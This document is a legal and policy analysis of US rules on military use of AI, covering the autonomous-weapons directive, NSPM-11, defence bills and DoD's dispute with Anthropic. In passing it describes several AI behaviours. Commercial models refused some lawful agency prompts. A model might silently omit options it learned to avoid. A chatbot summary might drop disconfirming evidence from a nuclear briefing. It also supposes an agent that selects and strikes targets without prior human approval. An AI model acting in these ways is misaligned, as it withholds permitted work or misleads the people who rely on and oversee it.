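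Early in the war, the United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The strike is not evidence that AI chose the school, but a targeting tool that relies on old records can repeat this kind of mistake quickly. A reviewer who checks the tool's output against the same records would not catch it. Requiring the data to be auditable would help only if someone audited them.

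### A tool that sends approved targets to a weapon

The division now connects the tool to a rocket launcher. The commander approves 12 targets on the screen, the software sends the coordinates, and the launcher fires without its crew doing anything more.

The launcher was already a weapon system, and the tool now does part of its work, so it is reasonable to treat the two as one semi-autonomous weapon system, since a person selected each target. The testing, interface and legal duties then apply to the tool as well as the launcher, but the senior review does not. DoD's acquisition guidance must require programme officials to document why a weapon is exempt from that review, so they have to record that a person selects the targets.

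The directive's text does not settle whether a data connection is enough to make a decision-support tool part of the launcher. If the crew still read each message and decided whether to fire, the tool would look more like a radio than a part of the launcher, and DoD could argue that only the launcher needed testing under the directive.

Small changes to the design could make the system autonomous. If the commander approves "any rocket launcher in this area" instead of 12 particular ones, the software selects the targets. It also selects targets if the designers let it replace an approved truck that has driven away with a similar one nearby. If the tool fires after 30 seconds unless the commander objects, it can engage without further input, and the commander is only supervising. Such a system would need senior review unless it fell under one of the exemptions for defensive or non-lethal weapons.

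A system's classification does not change if a tired commander clicks "approve" 12 times without looking, because the definition depends on who controls the decision to select targets, regardless of how much thought goes into it. The separate requirement for appropriate human judgement might cover the problem if a rushed screen design caused it. But the directive sets no minimum time per target and no limit on how many targets one person may approve.

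### An agent that selects and engages

Finally, suppose the brigade tells an AI agent to stop the enemy from crossing the river. The agent watches video from the drones, chooses vehicles and sends armed drones to attack them. An officer can watch and call off an attack, but does not have to approve it first.

The agent and the armed drones together make up an autonomous weapon system. The system is operator-supervised because the officer can intervene, but it is not exempt because the brigade is using it to attack a crossing force that includes soldiers. It therefore needs both senior reviews or a waiver. If the drones were previously non-autonomous, connecting them to the agent is a modification that needs its own review. A unit cannot avoid these requirements by calling the agent a planning tool.

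If the agent instead attacked the enemy's radio network with malicious software, the directive would not cover it because of the cyberspace exclusion. Some attacks could be hard to classify, since the directive's concept of non-kinetic force includes jamming a radio but not hacking it.

The directive also leaves a gap when people carry out the agent's orders. Suppose the agent sends a grid reference to a howitzer crew, who enter it and fire without knowing what is there. The system is not autonomous, because it cannot engage without the crew. It also does not fit the semi-autonomous definition well, because no operator meaningfully selected the target. DoD could reply that the crew selected it by deciding to fire, or that the howitzer is an ordinary gun firing unguided shells and is outside the directive. The law of war and the commander's responsibility would still apply, but the directive's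 tests might not, so an arrangement with more people in it could face fewer checks than a fully automated one.

The table gives the most likely result in each case under the 2023 text.

| Case | Likely status | Main provisions | Senior review | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot drafts a course of action | Not a weapon system | None for the chatbot; the directive governs any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons in the plan | No | Very little |
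| Tool nominates and ranks targets for a commander | Probably not a weapon system | Probably none; if it counts, testing, interface, training and legal review | No | Whether targeting software is "related equipment", and whether nominating a target amounts to selecting it |
| Tool passes approved targets directly to a weapon | Probably part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | Human judgement, testing, interface, training and legal review | No, if a person selects every target | Whether a data connection makes the tool part of the weapon |
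| Agent selects and engages | Autonomous weapon system, unless it is a cyberspace capability | All of the above | Yes, unless exempt or waived | Orders that human crews carry out; the border between cyber and other non-kinetic attacks |

### Should a tool that recommends targets count?

In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, argue that the directive does not cover decision-support tools. They divide military action into the decision to start an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of particular weapons against the resulting targets. They place decision-support tools in the targeting process, where people decide whether to pass a target on, and write that "those are not weapon systems." Horowitz's reading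 is good evidence of what DoD meant in 2023, but he has left the department, and an official applying the directive would have to start from its text.

The division between targeting and using a weapon is clearest when one follows the other. In the rocket launcher example, a single click completes the targeting process and begins the use of the weapon. The tool therefore takes part in both, and it is no longer enough to point out that a person decides in between.

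Bondar and Mande want the directive extended to software that assigns targets and directs drones. They argue that the directive's test depends on what the person does, not on what the system is made of, so this software should count as much as the drone that explodes. Otherwise, DoD would examine the munition closely but overlook where the decision to strike is made. They also want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, so they are not trying to slow DoD down.

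Their proposal is ambiguous about whether the directive would cover tools that only give advice. Their suggested definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", which would include the agent on the river but not a tool whose list a commander must approve. Yet they add that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a chatbot that recommends shelling a ford, or one that gives the wrong load limit for a bridge.

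The strongest reason to include advisory tools is that they can greatly narrow a commander's choice. In the earlier example, the commander saw 50 objects out of 10,000 and had no practical way to examine the rest. If commanders usually approve 48 of the 50, the software largely determines the outcome, especially given automation bias, and their formal power to refuse may give them little control.

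Horowitz and Kahn's side can reasonably reply that a high approval rate may mean the recommendations are good. Intelligence officers also discard most of what they see before briefing a commander, and nobody calls an intelligence section a weapon. If influence were the test, DoD would have to treat maps, weather forecasts and much of its staff work as parts of weapons, and reviews of harmless systems would crowd out reviews of the few dangerous ones.

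The comparison with an intelligence section is weaker than it looks, because a commander can ask an analyst how she knows that a building is a barracks, and a small team of analysts cannot nominate a thousand targets a day. Software can, and it can repeat one bad assumption across all of them. That is a good reason to test whether targeting tools miss civilians, rely on old data or can be deliberately deceived, but it does not require DoD to call them weapons. DoD could apply the directive's testing and training standards to any tool that nominates targets, and keep the senior review for systems that engage them. This approach would also cover the agent that sends orders to a howitzer crew, without affecting a chatbot that summarises a logistics estimate.

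### Whether DoD has revised the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, gave DoD 90 days, until 3 September, to update the autonomous weapons directive and requires a review every year after that. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also refers to the administration's wider AI policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and making AI reliable and controllable.

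DoD does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026. An unclassified one would normally appear in *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list. In mid-October, six weeks after the deadline, Horowitz and Kahn were still linking to the 2023 text for the Pentagon's definition. The 90-day deadline allowed fewer than 65 working days, while the normal process for a new directive takes 160. Missing the deadline did not cancel the existing directive, so the 2023 text still applies.

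The President's order does not tell DoD to extend the weapons directive to decision-support tools. But its policy that AI must be tested, reliable and controllable covers "all AI technologies adopted" for national security, not just weapons. The order also called for a separate policy on AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence and command-and-control systems. Rules on Maven may fit more naturally in that policy than in a weapons directive.

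Senator Ruben Gallego had raised the issue within a week of the order. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also asked who was responsible for reducing the harm such systems might do to civilians. He listed recommendations separately from both kinds of weapon, treating them as distinct from weapons but still something the directive should address. He requested answers by 26 June. He had not received a reply when NOTUS reported on the letter a week after he sent it.

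Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only an update. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he said it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, would write the review process and "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The systems it covers would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and let operators intervene. DoD would have to maintain a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is shorter and would mainly require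 DoD to update the directive. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*.

The Senate text could affect staffs more directly than the directive does. As NOTUS describes it, the bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. This rule would apply to planning whether or not the software was part of a weapon, so it would cover the plans officer who asked a chatbot how to hold the river. But the bill does not define that judgment, and an officer who read three AI-written plans and chose one might meet the requirement.

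## Limits on nuclear advice, casualty estimates and intelligence reports

The President and Congress have also made rules about particular kinds of AI advice, whether or not the software is connected to a weapon. The Biden administration issued the most specific ones in October 2024, restricting the use of AI in presidential nuclear decisions, estimates of civilian casualties and intelligence reports. President Trump rescinded them in June 2026, and neither he nor Congress appears to have published rules as specific since.

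### Whether the 2024 rules are still in force

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. The memorandum predicted that shared, general-purpose AI might take over work from many specialised tools (White House, 2024). The detailed limits were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It bound DoD and other agencies when they used AI as part of a national security system, a category that covers classified systems but not routine administration. The framework therefore probably applied to a chatbot that helped plan a battle, but not to one used to edit a leave request.

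On 5 June 2026, the White House issued NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework is the most obvious example of "associated guidance" because the White House released it alongside NSM-25 to fulfil one of that memorandum's requirements. It is less clear whether the phrase also cancels rules that DoD wrote to carry out the framework. NSPM-11 separately requires the Secretary to update DoD's policies after the new guidance comes out, which suggests that existing policies stay in place until then.

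The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the White House budget office had until 3 September to issue a replacement policy, but they do not appear to have published one. Under NSPM-11, they must keep it as close as is appropriate to the rules for civilian systems, which AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) summarises as requiring an AI strategy, a chief AI officer and risk management for high-impact uses. Civilian rules have little reason to mention air strikes or nuclear weapons, so a policy modelled on them would not restore the 2024 limits unless they were added separately. The public text of NSPM-11 has no limits on nuclear decisions or casualty estimates, though a classified annex, also due on 3 September, may contain some.

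Observers disagree about how much has changed. The privacy group EPIC criticizes NSPM-11 in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads NSPM-11 and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the weapons directive, sees "more continuity than change", as he explains in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026). One reason he gives is that both presidents' memoranda hold people in the chain of command accountable for AI.

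NSPM-11 removed the explicit prohibition on staffs using untested tools to produce casualty estimates. Horowitz is right about accountability, but holding a commander responsible for a bad estimate is different from forbidding the staff to produce it with an untested tool.

### Casualty and collateral damage estimates

The framework listed nine prohibited uses, most of which concerned individual rights. Three affected staff advice. Agencies could not use AI "with the intent or purpose to":

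- determine casualty and collateral damage estimates before a strike without rigorous testing of the tool and oversight by the trained people responsible for the estimates
- produce and circulate reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

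The first of these covered the whole estimate, including whether any civilians are present. Suppose the brigade on the river wants to shell a ford next to a village. A chatbot assumes that the danger area contains 40 houses and that a quarter of them are occupied, with four people in each, so it reports 40 civilians at risk. If refugees have arrived and three-quarters of the houses are occupied, the true figure is 120. An officer who checks only the arithmetic will find it correct. A trained analyst would ask where the occupancy rate came from, and tests on past cases might have shown that the chatbot tends to rely on old data.

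The framework required both testing and oversight, so a careful officer could not make up for an untested tool. The testing also had to cover the tool's "well-defined uses", and casualty estimation is not one of a general-purpose chatbot's uses unless somebody defines it and tests it. On a plain reading, then, a staff could not rely on an ordinary chatbot for these estimates. An officer could fairly argue that a chatbot's first guess does not "determine" anything if an analyst starts again from the evidence, but not if the analyst just approves the chatbot's number.

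Much of this wording came from DoD's own AI ethical principles, which do not depend on NSM-25, so DoD should still test such a tool. The framework had turned this general standard into a ban on going ahead without the tests. The military's separate procedure for estimating collateral damage, which relies on trained analysts, also predates the framework.

### Intelligence reports based solely on AI

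The rule on intelligence reports was easier to satisfy. A headquarters could circulate an assessment of the enemy's plans written entirely by a chatbot, as long as it warned readers that the assessment was based solely on AI output.

The word "solely" also left a large loophole. If an analyst rewrote one paragraph of a ten-page AI-written assessment, the headquarters could argue that the report no longer rested solely on AI and so needed no warning. The Army and Marine Corps labelling rules avoid this problem because they cover documents written partly with a chatbot.

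Separately from the framework, Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods. An analyst who passed off a chatbot's assessment as their own would have trouble meeting that standard. But the directive governs intelligence products, so it would not help a commander reading a logistics estimate.

### High-impact uses

The framework allowed high-impact uses if agencies took extra precautions. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a "principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, safety or certain other interests. Agencies also had to presume that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of certain listed activities. Those closest to staff work were:

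- using AI as the sole means of producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other threat, to inform decisions that could affect their safety or liberty
- identifying or tracking people in real time solely from biometric data, for military action

An AI-only intelligence report therefore needed these precautions even if it carried the required warning.

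Choosing a course of action was not on the list, but the general definition could include it. If a commander defends the near bank mainly because a chatbot ranked that plan first, the ranking is a principal basis for a decision on which soldiers' lives depend, but not if the commander relies on the officers' own comparison and only glances at the chatbot's. The definition was hard to apply because agencies had to review each use, including planned ones, while a chatbot's influence depends on how each commander treats its advice.

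Before a high-impact use, an agency had to write a risk assessment showing that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. It also had to take steps against automation bias and, where practicable, get an evaluation from someone who had not helped develop the system. These steps resemble those in DoD's voluntary toolkit, but the framework made them compulsory. The requirements took effect in April 2025, 180 days after the framework came out, and applied for a little over 13 months.

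An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these precautions for up to a year at a time. The officer had to determine in writing that following them would increase certain risks, unacceptably impede critical operations or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The national security adviser had to be told of each waiver within three days. This power did not cover the prohibited uses.

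A separate category covered decisions about federal personnel, including promotions and assessments of job performance. Using a chatbot to improve the wording of a performance review would probably have fallen outside this category, but using one in a way that significantly influenced the rating would have fallen within it. For uses within the category, the agency had to tell the person if AI had informed an adverse decision about them.

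### What Congress has enacted

Congress sets much of DoD's policy in the annual National Defense Authorization Act. A President cannot rescind a statute by memorandum, so these provisions survived NSPM-11.

Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, signed in December 2024, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to execute a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Positive action" means that somebody has to do something to launch, such as turn a key, and being able to stop an automatic launch is not enough. The section does not mention using AI to inform the President's decision. As a statement of policy, it lacks the force of a prohibition, but a DoD official who planned to automate a launch would have to explain why the plan did not contradict it.

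The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. It has nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Many promote adoption, while others order DoD to write standards. Section 1535 creates the AI Futures Steering Committee, where senior officials are to form policy on the evaluation, governance and risks of advanced AI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Another provision requires a standard way to assess the AI models that DoD already uses. These requirements do not bar staffs from using AI for any particular kind of advice. FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* (2025), an overview of the act's nuclear provisions, lists none on AI.

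Congress does not appear to have passed the act for fiscal year 2027 by early December 2026. The House passed its version in July (ExchangeMonitor, 2026, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*). In the Senate, a motion to begin considering a bill was withdrawn on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's text with the Senate committee's. The previous year's act became law in mid-December, so the timing is not unusual.

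Liang reports that the Senate committee's bill would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would also ban applying lethal force with AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Another section would order DoD to study how AI affects essential military skills, which could include the ability to write a plan by hand. To speed adoption, the bill would also have DoD prepare to use AI agents "at scale and speed", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

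The House committee took a different approach that would affect more staff work. Its markup would require DoD to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this includes systems for operational planning. A tool built to compare ways of defending the river would clearly qualify. A general-purpose chatbot might not, because the wording depends on a system's intended use, even though a major could still ask the chatbot for a battle plan. The provision would let DoD decide what the guidelines say.

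Individual senators proposed other wording in June:

- Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) covers AI that recommends "targets or courses of action", but only if the AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. A chatbot on a planner's laptop would fall outside it.
- Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) covers any DoD "artificial intelligence capability", which could include a chatbot. It requires human responsibility over the "use of force", however, and defines that as applying force against a target. Writing a plan is not applying force.
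- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *S. 4656* (2026) would ban AI for targeting nuclear weapons, according to Liang. The Senate committee left that ban out of its text.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should put the main elements of NSPM-11, including its accountability rules, into law (Nguyen and Horowitz). That would make them harder for a later President to undo, but it would not restore the 2024 prohibitions, which NSPM-11 does not contain.

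### A chatbot's summary in the President's nuclear briefing

Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons. In a suspected attack, satellites and radars detect a launch, officers judge whether the warning is real, and senior commanders brief the President on the threat and the possible responses. These steps inform the President's decision. Once the President chooses, officers and crews execute the decision. The officers confirm the President's identity and send a coded order, which the crews carry out.

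Suppose an officer has 12 pages of reports on a suspected launch and asks a chatbot on a classified network to summarize them in one page. The chatbot leaves out a sentence saying that a second radar has not confirmed the launch. The officer reads the page, finds it clear and puts it in the briefing.

The President, not a machine, still decides whether to launch, but may now believe that the evidence is stronger than it is. A missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and warning and assessment would use up part of that time. One officer reading the 12 pages of reports at two minutes a page would need 24 minutes. The summary is attractive because time is short, but for the same reason the officer cannot check it against the reports. Four officers could read three pages each in six minutes, but only if the headquarters had assigned and trained them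 beforehand.

On a narrow reading, the framework would not have prohibited this. An officer read the summary, so a human remained in the loop. The framework also applied only to uses with the "intent or purpose" of removing the human, and the officer wanted only to save time. Lawyers could also argue that a summary of existing reports is not an action "critical" to informing the President, because the commanders on the call know the evidence and can correct the summary.

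There is also a practical argument for reading the rule narrowly. Computers have processed missile-warning data for decades because no person could interpret the raw signals quickly enough. If every piece of software between a sensor and the President counted as removing a human, the framework would have prohibited the existing warning system, which its drafters can hardly have intended.

A wide reading would require a person to do the critical part of the work, which here is deciding what the President needs to know. An officer who sees only the chatbot's page cannot do that, because the officer cannot see what the chatbot left out. This reading still allows software to process the signals, as long as someone who has seen the underlying evidence judges what it means.

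The word "informing" is the best textual argument that the human-in-the-loop requirement covers the steps before the President's decision. The President is human, so if the President's own decision were enough to meet the requirement, the framework would not have needed to mention those steps. Reading "informing *and* executing" to cover only actions that do both would leave the rule applying to almost nothing, because hardly any action does both.

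A false alarm in 1979 also supports the wide reading. That November, a training scenario got into the computers of the North American air defence command and appeared as a large Soviet missile attack. Officers caught the error by checking the data coming directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. An officer who had only a summary of the display could not have made that check.

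The broad reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the framework requires intent, so it probably would not have applied to a careless officer. The case would have been much clearer if a headquarters had designed the chatbot to send its summaries directly to the President's screen without human review.

The Senate committee's proposed ban is open to a similar dispute. If using AI "for" a decision includes using it to prepare the decision, the ban would cover the summary. But the wording more naturally means that AI may not make the decision. The committee's omission of Gillibrand's targeting ban is weak evidence for this reading, because the committee may have had other reasons for leaving it out. The quoted wording also covers only starting a launch or detonation, while the framework also covered decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. A misleading summary could matter just as much when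 a President is deciding whether to accept a ceasefire.

The table applies each rule to the one-page summary. Even if a rule does not cover the summary, other rules, such as those on classified data, may still prohibit it.

| Rule | Kind of rule | Status in early December 2026 | Would it catch the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework, nuclear decisions | Prohibition | Rescinded | Probably not on a narrow reading; possibly on a wide one; yes if the design left out human review |
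| 2024 framework, casualty estimates | Prohibition unless the agency meets two conditions | Rescinded | Only if the chatbot produced its own casualty figures |
| 2024 framework, AI-only reports | Prohibition unless the reader gets a warning | Rescinded | Probably not, because people wrote the underlying reports |
| 2024 framework, high-impact uses | Compulsory precautions, which the chief AI officer could waive | Rescinded | Yes, if the summary was a principal basis for the decision |
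| NSPM-11 | Presidential direction on testing and accountability | In force | No specific rule in the public text |
| 2025 act, section 1638 | Statement of policy | In force | No, because its human-action principle concerns execution |
| 2026 act, section 1535 | Duty to set up a committee and report | In force | No |
| 2027 bill, Senate committee text | Prohibition | Not law | Probably not |
| 2027 bill, House committee markup | Duty to write guidelines | Not law | Only if DoD's guidelines covered such a use |

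Congress or DoD could settle the dispute over "informing" by naming the step a person must take. For example, a rule could require an officer who has read the original reports to sign any AI-written summary before it enters a nuclear briefing. The chatbot could still write the summary, but the officer would have a chance to notice that the second radar was missing.

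## How the January 2026 strategy changed waivers and supplier limits

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth sent the combatant commanders and other senior leaders a strategy that called for a board with the power to waive requirements not found in statute (Department of War, 2026). Most of the rules that affect a staff's use of AI come from DoD itself, so the board could waive them. The strategy also directed DoD to use AI models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to drop two such restrictions, and the resulting dispute was still in the courts in late November.

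### What "AI-first" means for a planning staff

Hegseth wants DoD to become an "AI-first" force, which he distinguishes from adding AI to existing routines. He wants offices to rebuild processes the way they would have designed them with today's AI. The Army's planning process, for instance, assumes that officers need hours to develop a course of action. A staff that gets drafts in minutes might compare ten options instead of three, but its officers would have to check all ten drafts.

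The strategy accepts more risk in order to move faster. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI's behaviour matches what people intend. This may be true of long-term competition between armed forces, but it is a poor guide for a headquarters deciding whether to trust a particular plan.

Three of the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects" are close to staff work:

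- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, so this project covers both advice and the use of weapons.
- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up simulations that use AI. A staff could use these to play a course of action against the enemy's likely reactions.
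- **GenAI.mil** gives commercial models to all three million DoD personnel, eventually at every classification level.

Hegseth set short deadlines, counted from 9 January:

- **30 days (8 February):** each service chief and combatant commander names an official to lead the integration of AI, and each component picks at least three projects of its own to follow the seven.
- **90 days (9 April):** the CDAO sets benchmarks for the objectivity of models.
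- **180 days (8 July):** DoD puts "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services.
- **Six months (9 July):** the intended users of each of the seven projects give a first demonstration of it.

Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review, so a headquarters that wants to check whether its officers can still plan by hand may have to justify the expense. The CDAO must also measure how fast DoD deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and these figures will largely determine future funding. The strategy does not list error rates, though a measure of mission impact could include them.

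DoD must also be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Proper testing could fit into that time if the test examples were prepared in advance. Five people could mark one new model's answers on 50 common staff tasks, with 100 examples of each, in about a month. But the security approval has to fit into the same 30 days.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Normally only the official who issued a DoD rule, or a superior, can waive it. The strategy gives much of that power to a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was to set up the board, which may "waive non-statutory requirements" and refer other obstacles to higher officials for an immediate decision. The CDAO also reports to Michael, so he oversees both the office that spreads AI through DoD and the board that can waive rules on it.

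Two things narrow the broad term "non-statutory". First, the board cannot waive an order from the President, even though it is not a statute, because the Secretary cannot delegate a power he does not have. Second, the waiver power appears in a paragraph about data sharing, ATOs, testing, contracting, hiring and other policies that slow "rapid experimentation and fielding". A requirement to test a planning tool before a brigade receives it clearly belongs on that list, but an officer's duty to check the tool's answers probably does not, since it applies after the tool is in use.

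The table applies this reasoning to the main rules on staff use. The strategy itself does not list which rules the board may waive.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| No classified information in unclassified tools | Presidential order and criminal law | No |
| No CUI in public chatbots | Presidential order, federal regulation and DoD guidance | No, apart from any DoD additions to the federal rules |
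| No personal or health data in GenAI.mil | Navy and Marine Corps orders, probably based on privacy law | Only where the orders go further than the law |
| ATO and Impact Level | DoD procedures under federal information security law | Much of the procedure, but not the legal duty to protect the system |
| Testing under the AI ethical principles | Secretary's memorandum | Probably, but the President's June 2026 memorandum also calls for testing |
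| Users verify and label AI output | Army and Marine Corps guidance | Possibly, on a broad reading |
| Reviewer and notice for public affairs work | DoD instruction | Possibly, on a broad reading |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | DoDD 3000.09, which has its own waiver procedure | Unclear |
| Generative AI toolkit | Voluntary, unless a component requires it | Only a component's requirement to use it |
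| People must act to carry out a nuclear order | Statement of policy in the 2025 defence act | No |

A waiver doesn't change who is responsible for mistakes. Suppose the board waives the tests for a tool that compares courses of action, so a brigade gets it in February instead of June. The major who uses the tool is still responsible for the plan, and the commander for the decision, but neither has the test results that would have shown them which of the tool's answers to doubt.

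The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or tell a tool's users about them. A staff officer could reasonably assume that a tool on a DoD network has passed the usual tests even if the board waived them. A short notice on the tool's opening screen would solve this problem at almost no cost.

DoD can also change its rules without the board. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy, so the office can rewrite a rule for everyone instead of waiving it for one project.

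### Responsible AI without supplier limits

Hegseth put his changes to Responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy does not repeal or mention DoD's five ethical principles. It adds two conditions on the models DoD buys.

Under the strategy's objectivity requirement, DoD must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and the CDAO's objectivity benchmarks are to be a main criterion in choosing models. Such a benchmark could test whether a model gives the correct load limit for a bridge, but it could not easily test a recommendation, because there is no agreed right answer. A model can also be free of ideology and still get travel times wrong, so a good objectivity score would not show that it is fit for planning.

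The other condition is that models be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy sets out what a supplier's customers may not do with its product. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, points out that the "any lawful use" clause conflicts with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies normal in commercial AI. The firm suggests some companies may need two versions of their products.

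### How a supplier can limit what a staff does

A supplier can restrict how a military staff uses its model through the contract or through the model's behaviour. Judge Rita Lin describes both in her 2026 ruling for Anthropic, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

Anthropic's policy for DoD prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these contractual limits depended on users obeying them, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see DoD's prompts. The companies that supplied Claude to DoD on their own platforms had agreed to the policy, so officers might work under terms they had never read. If an officer asked Claude to compare three plans, one of which used an autonomous munition, the request would probably comply, because Claude would not be choosing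 the munition's targets. But a staff lawyer would have to interpret another organisation's contract to determine that.

A model's refusals come from its training, so removing a clause from a contract does not change them. DoD could buy a model for any lawful use and still find that it refuses a lawful request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A military staff could have the same problem if it asked a commercial model how an enemy might blow up a bridge.

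When a model openly refuses a task, the officer is inconvenienced but knows about it and can do the work another way. It would be worse if the model silently left out an option it had learned to avoid. Before-and-after tests on staff tasks could find such gaps, which is another reason to keep testing when the board offers to waive the tests.

### DoD's dispute with Anthropic

DoD began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 it had Claude Gov, a version for national security users. Anthropic's policy for DoD allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always included the two prohibitions. DoD did not treat the prohibitions as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million.

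In the autumn of 2025, DoD and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. DoD told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its ban on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for warfare without human control. He also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another supplier.

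DoD objected to a company having any say over lawful operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits at a meeting on 4 December, but only if DoD called them in real time to ask. That would have been more flexible than a flat ban but unworkable for a headquarters with minutes to decide. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told DoD he had no objection to that use.

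Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, DoD would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving DoD and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he made the formal supply chain risk designations on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

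Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
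| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend it |
| Main ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August | Upheld it by 2 to 1 on 25 September |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also rejected the government's security argument, because Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once DoD had deployed it, and DoD and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. Lin noted that the government had first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then changed its argument to say that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. She added that DoD remained free to choose another supplier.

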